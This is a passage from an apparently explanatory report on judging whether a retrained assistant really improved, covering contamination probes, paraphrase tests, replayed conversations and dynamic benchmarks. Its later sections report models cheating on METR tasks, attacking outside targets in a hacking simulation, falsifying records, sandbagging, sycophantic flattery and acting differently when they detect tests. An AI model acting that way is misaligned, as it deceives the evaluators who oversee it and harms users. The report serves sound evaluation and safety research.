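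The simple model of suspicion from earlier offers a way to combine the two kinds of error. Let H be the share of false claims that the assistant corrects and F the share of true claims that it wrongly corrects. Psychologists measure how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

In that model, lowering the threshold raised the rate of wrong corrections from 1.9% to 6.7% but left d′ at 3.0.

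M3's gain is small enough that the same kind of shift could explain it. Suppose M2 scores about 82.1% on the fresh set, as it does on edition B. M3 could then score 1.5 points higher with no improvement in d′ if wrong corrections rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. On 1,000 true claims, that is 22 wrong corrections instead of 19, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The test could detect a large shift, such as a rise to 6.7%, but it could not rule out a small one.

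Tests of the opposite error are often much smaller than that. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of using rewards to train models to judge whether evidence is sufficient, tests for false alarms on 281 well-formed claims. But only five were explicitly held out, and the study has no record of a check for overlap between its 1,063 training prompts and the evaluation prompts. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent items, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for five items. Lowering the limit to 1% requires about 300 items with no mistakes.

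The items also have to be independent. In another of the study's tests, people rated 40 outputs in each condition, but these were repeated answers to only eight task templates. A rough formula for the effective number of items is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where m is the number of outputs per template and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same template. With five outputs per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 outputs carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The study states plainly that its confidence intervals ignore this. The invented team would run into the same trouble if it produced its true claims by filling different city names into a few sentences.

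### Memorization probes and paraphrase tests

If a gain fails to carry over, the team will want to know whether memorization is to blame. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, describe four ways to look for earlier exposure to a test:

- searching the training data
- asking the model to produce examples from the test
- checking whether the model's output matches the test's reference text word for word
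- comparing results on tests from before and after the model's training data was collected

The first three methods rarely give false alarms but miss a lot, so finding nothing doesn't show that a model is clean. Comparing dates catches more, but newer tests may also differ in other ways.

The invented team knows that M3 trained on 85 of the items, but not whether M3 learned anything beyond them or whether edition B had leaked into M2's original training data. The team can easily check either model for word-for-word memorization by giving it the first half of a message and seeing whether it completes the rest exactly. The team can also compare M3's replies with the replies in its training data, since many developers train a model to predict only the reply and not the user's message.

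A subtler probe measures the probability the model assigns to a text. If trained items consistently get higher probabilities than similar untrained ones, the model has retained something about them. But the two groups must really be similar. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, found that coding items looked clearly different from items in other domains even when none had been in the training data. A probe that compared edition B with ordinary chats might therefore detect only the benchmark's style.

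*WildTrace* fine-tuned a separate model on each of four domains and tested each model on all four. A sound probe should do no better than guessing on the three domains a model had not trained on. The invented team can apply a similar control by running its probe on M2 as well as M3. M2 trained on neither the 85 training items nor the held-back ones, so if the probe separates the two sets in M2, it is responding to something other than retraining.

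A paraphrase test uses the models' answers instead of their probabilities. The team rewords each of the 85 training messages without changing the claim and runs both snapshots on the new versions. If M3 passes all the originals but only 40 of the paraphrases, and M2 passes 20 of the paraphrases, much of M3's success depends on the exact wording.

The results of such a test can be hard to interpret because rewording can make a question easier or harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test of six models on 100 MMLU questions in their original form, in a paraphrase, and in a version that referred to things indirectly. The study assumes that a model relying only on reasoning would score the same on all three. But GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the originals, 67.7% on the paraphrases, and 59.4% on the indirect versions. The paraphrases may have been clearer,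 or the higher score may be due to chance, since the margin of error on 100 questions is several points. The team should check its paraphrases on a model that has never seen the originals.

A model can also memorize an item in a way that carries over to other wordings, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data that included paraphrased MMLU test questions, and both models scored no better than guessing on the original questions. However, personal details from paraphrased biographies could still be extracted, with 89% accuracy in one case. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded programming problems, accuracy on the originals rose. A drop in accuracy on paraphrases is therefore good evidence that a model memorized the wording, but the absence of a drop does little to rule out memorization.

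A team can check whether its paraphrase test detects memorization by deliberately training a model to memorize the test items. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) used this design on 20 datasets. It fine-tuned a model on some items, then compared the model's results on those items, on a different split of the same dataset, and on paraphrases of the training items. The invented team could train a copy of M2 on only the 85 messages and replies until it reproduced every reply. If that copy also passed most of the paraphrases, the paraphrase test could not detect memorization and the team should drop it.

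### Training both models before comparing them

Another way to deal with familiarity is to give every model the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt fine-tuned all the models on the same large set of practice questions before testing them. They distinguish training on the test data, which is widely considered cheating, from training on the test task, such as practising multiple-choice questions. They regard training on the task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of it.

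They had 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and estimated the newer models' advantage with the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in its initial training, and c is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above r, the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. Before the extra training, θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was about half a point on each, too small to distinguish from zero.

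To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the older models and trained some copies on the practice questions. These copies scored 9 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. Training both groups again removed the lead. So the method can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

Training models on practice examples before comparing them can't easily separate familiarity with a task from skill at it. The practice set for GSM8K had about 600,000 mathematics examples, and a model could learn some mathematics from those. If an older model catches up after that much training, its earlier disadvantage may have been a real lack of skill that was easy to fix. The experiment with ARC and HellaSwag is better evidence for an effect of format, because the models learned nothing during it.

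A lead can also remain after the extra training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then did badly on a multiple-choice test of that subject. The filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, which could have lowered the score. After fine-tuning on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the filtered model still did significantly worse than the unfiltered one, so it most likely lacked the knowledge.

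Many benchmarks have no suitable practice set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, March 2026) describes a version that doesn't need one. First, the model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task. Then it answers each test question many times without seeing the correct answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that agree with the majority.

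The researchers applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematical base model, which had received only its initial training, and to several fine-tuned variants of it. The variants' reported scores averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. After the two steps, this lead almost disappeared, although one variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage.

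Both steps matter. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first step diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because the reward required only that it agree with itself. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a mathematics test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half, which suggests that training on the test questions isn't cheating. In one timing comparison, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as a plain evaluation, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a practice set.

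Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains in reasoning actually reflect greater familiarity, which goes further than their evidence. Several of the variants also got their scores through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it isn't surprising that the base model catches up after the same kind of training. The 27-point lead also relies on scores from the original papers, which may have used different settings. One fine-tuned Llama model was reported to score 50.0% on a mathematics test but scored only 46.3% after the extra training, which suggests that the two figures are not fully comparable.

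For the invented team, the method has a more basic problem. M3 is M2 plus some training, so giving M2 similar training would just produce another M3. Majority voting could even do harm, because the majority answer is wrong on items where M2 usually lets the false claim pass. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, say the approach compares models' potential. They accept that direct evaluation is still useful for judging a model that is ready for deployment, which is the team's task. Training before testing is more useful for a company choosing which of several models to adapt.

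### A diagnostic that shared the reward's weakness

Any of these tests can fail if the measurement has the same weakness as the training signal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a deliberately bad reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but did not depend on whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

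The model may not have become worse at law. The prompt required a final line giving the answer, and the share of replies with such a line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward favoured replies longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so the model kept writing until it ran out of space. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or the limit cut its answers off. They also used only one model and one training run.

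To detect this kind of failure, they had designed a Confidence Theater Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a reply looks like a lawyer's work. It combined citations, jargon and length, the same three features the reward used, but the way the formula scaled them made it depend almost entirely on length. After training, nearly all replies scored close to 1 and nearly all were wrong, so the score could no longer separate good replies from bad ones.

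The average had risen from 0.84 to 0.98, which mostly reflected longer replies. An alert researcher might have taken the rise as a warning, but the score had been high from the start. A second check, on whether citations looked plausible, did no better. It required only that each party's name have at least three letters, so all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's replies in one test set passed. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward. Here, counting the replies that contained an answer would have been enough to reveal the problem.

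The invented team should ask the same question about its judge. If the team used the judge to reward M3 or to select its training replies, some of the 60 gains on the fresh set may be replies that get a good grade from the judge without correcting the user. A second judge model with the same rubric might have the same fault. People who don't know which snapshot produced which reply should grade all 105 changed items. For many claims, a program can also check whether the reply contains the right fact, such as the word "Canberra".

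### From results to a diagnosis

M3's results fit two of the patterns in the table below. M3 does far better on the failures it was trained on than on the held-back ones, and its small net gain on the fresh set combines many improvements with many regressions.

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained failures pass, but held-back ones barely beat a re-run of the old model | Mostly memorized replies | Paraphrases of the trained items, with a deliberately contaminated copy as a control |
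| Held-back failures improve, but a fresh parallel set does not | Near-copies on both sides of the split, or too many choices based on the held-back items | A search for overlap, then a second fresh set |
| The fresh set improves, but other benchmarks or formats do not | A gain specific to the benchmark's style | The same new claims in two formats |
| Correction of false claims improves, but wrong corrections rise and d′ stays the same | A greater readiness to object | More true claims, sorted by subject and by the harm an error would do |
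| A small net gain hides many gains and losses | Run-to-run noise, or one ability traded for another | Several runs of both snapshots, and a reading of every changed item |
| The judge's scores rise, but people see no improvement | Replies fitted to the judge | Blind human grading and a check that shares no features with the reward |
| Every test improves and wrong corrections do not rise | A general improvement | A comparison with behaviour in real use |

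## Comparing test results with behaviour in use

Even if M3 had improved on every test in that table, the invented team would still need to check how it behaves with real users. A fresh parallel set follows the benchmark's specification, so it leaves out whatever the benchmark's writers didn't think of. Its messages may also look like tests, and a capable model may detect this. The scoring rule may still reward something the team doesn't want.

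OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two new tests that gave very different impressions of the model. In OpenAI's own test, models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier but forbidden target planted nearby. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute simulated hard exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. A developer who had only the first test's results might have concluded that Astra keeps to its assignment.

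### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

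The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest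 estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's usual rule makes sense for judging whether work is acceptable, but it makes a higher score after retraining hard to interpret. The model may be cheating less and solving more tasks honestly, or it may be cheating in ways that the evaluators miss. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. A developer should therefore publish the number of detected exploits and the score under each rule.

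### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also pass its tests because none of them covers the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

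Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

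The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But no release test measured sycophancy, so the update could pass every test and still violate the spec.

The A/B test was also a poor safeguard because it shared a weakness with the training. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which its A/B tests also use as one measure. A model that learned to please users would do well on both the reward and that measure. Sahoo and Shenk found the same problem with their legal model, whose diagnostic used the same features as its reward.

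OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so how much user ratings contributed is uncertain.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

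### Replaying real conversations

A team can test a new model in conditions closer to real use, without exposing anyone to it, by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI. They randomly sampled messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could check the forecasts they had made from the replays.

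They used de-identified conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy and simplify the work, but the results may not apply to the excluded conversations. A temporary chat about an illness, for instance, would not be in the sample.

When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

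That correlation makes the forecasts look more precise than they were. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecast can be several times too high or too low and still fit the overall pattern. For GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the replays, which did better in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

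Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. Outside evaluators can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

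The invented team's main difficulty is the number of messages it would have to replay. Suppose one message in 20 contains a false claim. In 1,000 replayed messages, M2 would miss about 9 of the 50 false claims, and M3's gain of 1.5 points would prevent less than one of those misses. The team needs about 3,700 false claims to detect such a gain, so it would have to replay about 74,000 messages.

A replay of one reply also can't show what would happen next. M3 might correct a false claim and then back down as soon as the user objects. The earlier replies in each conversation came from M2, so M3 has to continue a conversation it might have handled differently from the start.

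### Evidence after release

Once M3 is in service, the team can use several kinds of live evidence, each with its own bias:

| Check | What it can reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release to a random share of users | Differences between M2 and M3 with similar users at the same time | User approval may reward the fault, and a short trial misses slow effects |
| Random review of transcripts | Ordinary behaviour, including faults that nobody reported | The sample contains few rare failures, and reviewers miss some errors |
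| Complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test | Only people who notice a problem complain |
| Reversals, where someone later undoes or overrules the model's work | Errors serious enough to correct | Nobody reverses an error that nobody checks |
| Later outcomes | Whether a reply helped or harmed the user | The evidence arrives slowly, and other events affect it |

Random assignment matters in a staged release because volunteers for an early version are probably more enthusiastic than other users. But it can't correct for a misleading measure. Suppose users approve of 80% of replies that leave a false claim alone and 60% of replies that correct it. M2 corrects about 82% of false claims, so it would get about 64% approval on those messages. If the team chose the version with the highest approval, it would prefer an assistant that corrected no false claims, at 80%, to one that corrected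 them all, at 60%.

Complaints have a similar bias. Someone who thinks Australia's parliament is in Sydney has no reason to complain when M2 recommends a hotel there, but may well complain when M3 corrects the mistake. So complaints could rise because the assistant has improved. Complaints are much better at revealing wrong corrections, since a user who knows the right answer is likely to notice the error.

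Complaints also don't show how common an error is. OpenAI warns that it expects error rates to be much higher on its set of user-flagged conversations than in ordinary use. The set is useful for finding errors to fix, but the team needs a random sample of conversations to estimate how often users encounter them.

Later outcomes come closest to what the team cares about. The team could ask some users after their trip whether their hotel was in the right city, but few would answer, and some would have found out about the mistake elsewhere. For dangerous medicine doses, the team should have people review a sample of conversations about medicine doses, starting on the first day, rather than wait for outcomes.

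### Measuring evaluation awareness

If M3 does better on tests than with users, this may be because it recognizes tests. The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model, in its replies or written reasoning, mentions being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1% of test cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

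Researchers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, it identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This method measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, but the model may not do so unprompted.

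A third method looks inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied it to six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then computed

v = (1/n) · Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)] and s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖.

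Here a(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x at one layer of the model, xᵢ⁺ is the real-user prompt in pair i, and xᵢ⁻ is the evaluator prompt. The direction v is the average difference between a(xᵢ⁺) and a(xᵢ⁻), and a lower score s(x) means the model represents x more like an evaluator prompt.

At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen test prompt had a higher internal score for being test-like than a randomly chosen real prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had detected a test. The internal score correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an answer contained such a sign. A model may therefore detect a test without mentioning it. But the real prompts were everyday chats and the test prompts were benchmark questions, so the score may partly reflect subject or style.

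None of these measures shows whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. To find out, researchers have to alter that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarizes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave in a test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work when researchers know there is a difference to find.

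The result was harder to interpret on a production model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Claude might therefore cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or Claude might recognize misuse partly by noticing that a request looks staged, in which case it would do the same with real requests.

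Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words, so counting its remarks would miss some of it.

### Learning the rule or learning when someone is checking

A rise in awareness can make a model look better even if its behaviour with users stays the same. Let a be the share of test items that the model recognizes as tests, r_a its failure rate on those items, and r_u its failure rate on the rest. Its overall failure rate is

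r = a · r_a + (1 − a) · r_u.

Suppose M2 recognizes 20% of edition B's items as tests and fails 1.5% of those and 22% of the others. It then fails 17.9% overall and scores 82.1%. If retraining raises the share of items it recognizes to 80% and changes nothing else, the failure rate drops to 5.6% and the score rises to 94.4%. The model would still miss 22% of false claims in users' messages, because it doesn't mistake those messages for tests.

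In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied models in scenarios where they could misbehave covertly. In one, a model has to record measurements that exceed a limit, and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. In another, it learns that a high score on a set of questions will prevent its deployment, and can answer badly on purpose. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved.

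In March 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up on how this reasoning developed during o3's training. During one stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, before any safety training, the share of runs in these tests that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks were alignment tests. OpenAI also tracked metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how a task's graders or overseers work.

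OpenAI then compared a snapshot from late in that stage with the released o3, which had also gone through safety training. In the measurement scenario, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned that it should not falsify records, or learned to behave well because of the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

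Greater awareness of being tested doesn't always go with better behaviour. In the question-set scenario, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, while deliberately bad answers rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. When OpenAI changed the scenario so that low scores, rather than high ones, would prevent deployment, reasoning about the evaluation no longer increased during reinforcement learning. The model's attention to the test seems to have depended on whether there was a reason to answer badly.

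OpenAI's results for Astra raise the same question. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, and Sol's in 2.8%.

When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Voiced awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but this comparison provides little evidence about awareness that the models did not express in their reasoning. OpenAI also judged misconduct by reading the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct there. Some of the fall could therefore come from misconduct that was harder to detect.

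Apollo's own tests of Astra were inconclusive for a similar reason. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests at one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which a model reasons about its graders much like a contaminated test.

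Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's hacking simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the test overstates the danger. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so a model's belief that its targets are fake is a weak safeguard.

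The invented team can look for signs that M3 recognizes tests by repeating its comparison of two formats, this time with replayed conversations as the second format. If M3 improves only on edition B's short messages, users won't get the full benefit. M3 may recognize those messages as tests, or it may just have learned their format.

### Agreement and rare failures

If M3 beats M2 on fresh items, in replays and in a randomized release, the style of edition B can't easily explain the improvement, because real users don't write in that style. This agreement is much stronger evidence if different graders score the tests and the live conversations. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which is sensible for checking a forecast. But if those graders overlooked a kind of misconduct, the forecast and the measured rate could match and both be too low.

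Even several good checks that agree say little about rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In a study of WildChat, OpenAI notes that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs about three times in 100,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, such a failure would happen about 50 times a week, and users might not report any of them.

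Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose 1% of the invented assistant's conversations concern medicines. If the team reviews 5,000 of these and finds 10 dangerous errors, the error rate for medicines is 0.2%, which adds 0.002 percentage points to the rate for all conversations. A random sample of 5,000 from all conversations would include only about 50 about medicines, most likely with no dangerous errors among them.

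This works only if the team can guess where the danger is. Old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on a tool the assistant doesn't have yet. The AI Security Institute also acknowledges that its tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. Reviewers of live transcripts could also miss the sabotage if it looked like an ordinary mistake.

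## Repeating the loop and renewing the benchmark

The invented team probably won't stop at one round. If it retrains the assistant every month, it will add each month's failures to the next training set and use each month's scores to help decide what to try next. Training on new failures can undo what earlier rounds taught and stall progress. The test set also gradually stops being an independent check, even if nobody trains on its items, because the team keeps choosing whatever scores well on it.

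### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Researchers tried repeated rounds of testing and retraining before chatbots became common. Adversarial NLI is a 2020 dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the dataset grew over three rounds. In each round, annotators read a passage and tried to write a statement that the current model would misjudge. The researchers then trained stronger models on the collected examples and used those models as the next round's targets.

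Models that scored over 90% on two older datasets for this task scored at most 50% on the second and third rounds. Yet in the later rounds, crowd workers fooled the target models in fewer than one attempt in ten. The low scores show that people can find a model's errors if they look for them, but they are a poor guide to how often the model would fail on ordinary passages.

Kiela and colleagues built a website, Dynabench, to continue this work. Visitors write an example, a model answers at once, and other people check the examples that seem to have fooled it. The researchers hoped that each round's data would both test current models and train better ones. For a fourth round of inference examples, they chose two models with different architectures as targets, so that the new examples would not reflect the weaknesses of just one. The invented team should take the same care, because items written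 to fool M2 will make M2 look worse than M3 even if the two are equally good.

### Why repeated rounds can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether such a cycle can keep improving models indefinitely. Their mathematical model uses classifiers that give each case one of two labels. D is the distribution of all the cases that matter, and D₀ is the data the researchers start with. Each round t has three steps:

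1. Train a classifier h_t on the current data D_t. Training is imperfect, so the error rate on D_t can be up to ε above the best possible.
2. Collect a fair sample of all the cases in D that h_t gets wrong.
3. Mix D₀ and all the error collections so far, in equal parts, to make D_{t+1}.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case.

Suppose first that training is perfect (ε = 0) and that some classifier could label every case correctly. Then no classifier repeats an error that is in its training data, so no two classifiers make the same error, and a vote of three is always right.

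With imperfect training, some errors overlap. If D₀ and D are the same, the first classifier gets at most a share ε of cases wrong. Its errors make up half of the second classifier's training data, so the second can repeat at most 2ε of them, and both are wrong together on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most

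2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If D₀ differs from D, the bound grows by 8εd, where d measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between D₀ and D.

For ε = 0.01, three rounds reduce the guaranteed error rate from 1% to 0.11%. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 11%, which is worse than the 10% that a single round guarantees. But the three overlaps can't all reach their limits together. The last overlap reaches 6ε² only if the second classifier makes all its permitted errors on the original data and the third makes all of its on examples the second gets wrong. In that case, neither repeats any of the first classifier's errors. Allowing for this lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6% for ε = 0.1.

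More rounds may not help further. For any number of rounds from three up, and any weights in the mixture or the vote, Shirali and colleagues construct a problem where the vote still gets at least ε²/8 of cases wrong, or 0.125% when ε = 0.1. The proof requires 1/ε to be a whole number and the classifiers to be flexible enough to label some set of 8/ε² cases (800 when ε = 0.1) in every possible way.

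For ε = 0.1, the construction has 800 equally likely cases. Each classifier gets 20 of them wrong, including one that they all get wrong. This shared case makes up 5% of any earlier collection of errors, so a new classifier can get it wrong again and stay within the 10% error it is allowed. No vote can correct an error that every classifier makes, so the vote's error rate is at least 1 in 800, or 0.125%.

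The construction also shows how a model can forget. After 20 rounds, the errors of at least one earlier classifier make up no more than 5% of the mixture, so a new classifier can repeat all those errors and still keep its error within 10%. Similarly, an assistant that scores 95% on a benchmark with 20 equal monthly parts could be failing every case from one month. The invented team should therefore report a separate score for each month's cases.

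### Label noise

Wrong labels make repeated rounds worse. Suppose a share δ of cases have random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree, and δ is larger than ε. If δ = 0.2, any classifier gets half of the randomly labelled cases wrong, which is 10% of all cases. If ε = 0.1, it gets at most another 10% wrong. At least half of the collected errors are therefore noise, and mixing the errors equally with the starting data raises the noisy share from 20% to at least 35%. Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy cases make up at least a fixed share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε.

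The same thing would happen to the invented team if it never removed its 50 faulty items. If retraining fixed half of the 170 real failures and the team kept only the items the model still failed, faulty items would rise from 23% to 37% of the failures.

### A more complex design, and two simulations

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a hierarchical design. It runs the three-round process, treats the vote as a single classifier, collects the vote's errors and adds them to the data for another three rounds. After a third run of the process, a final vote combines the three votes. This takes nine rounds of data collection and reduces the error rate to the order of ε³. When D₀ and D are the same, the upper bound is 543ε³, and the worst-case error is at least ε³/2.

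For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.054%, about half that of the simple design. For ε = 0.1, it is 54%, which is too high to be useful. The hierarchical bound is better than 11ε² only when ε is below about 0.02, so the extra work has a proven benefit only for classifiers that are already very accurate.

To see whether progress also stalls outside a worst case, Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset. They trained a small network and kept only the examples it labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In each round they trained a new network, giving more weight to examples that earlier networks got wrong. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the networks' vote levelled off above zero.

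The vote's error rate early in a run hardly predicted its final error rate. A better predictor was how often the vote also made an error that two classifiers shared. This frequency correlated with the final error rate at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 when measured at round 4, and at 0.68 on SNLI when measured at round 6. A team that repeats the loop should therefore watch whether the same cases keep failing, even when the overall score looks good.

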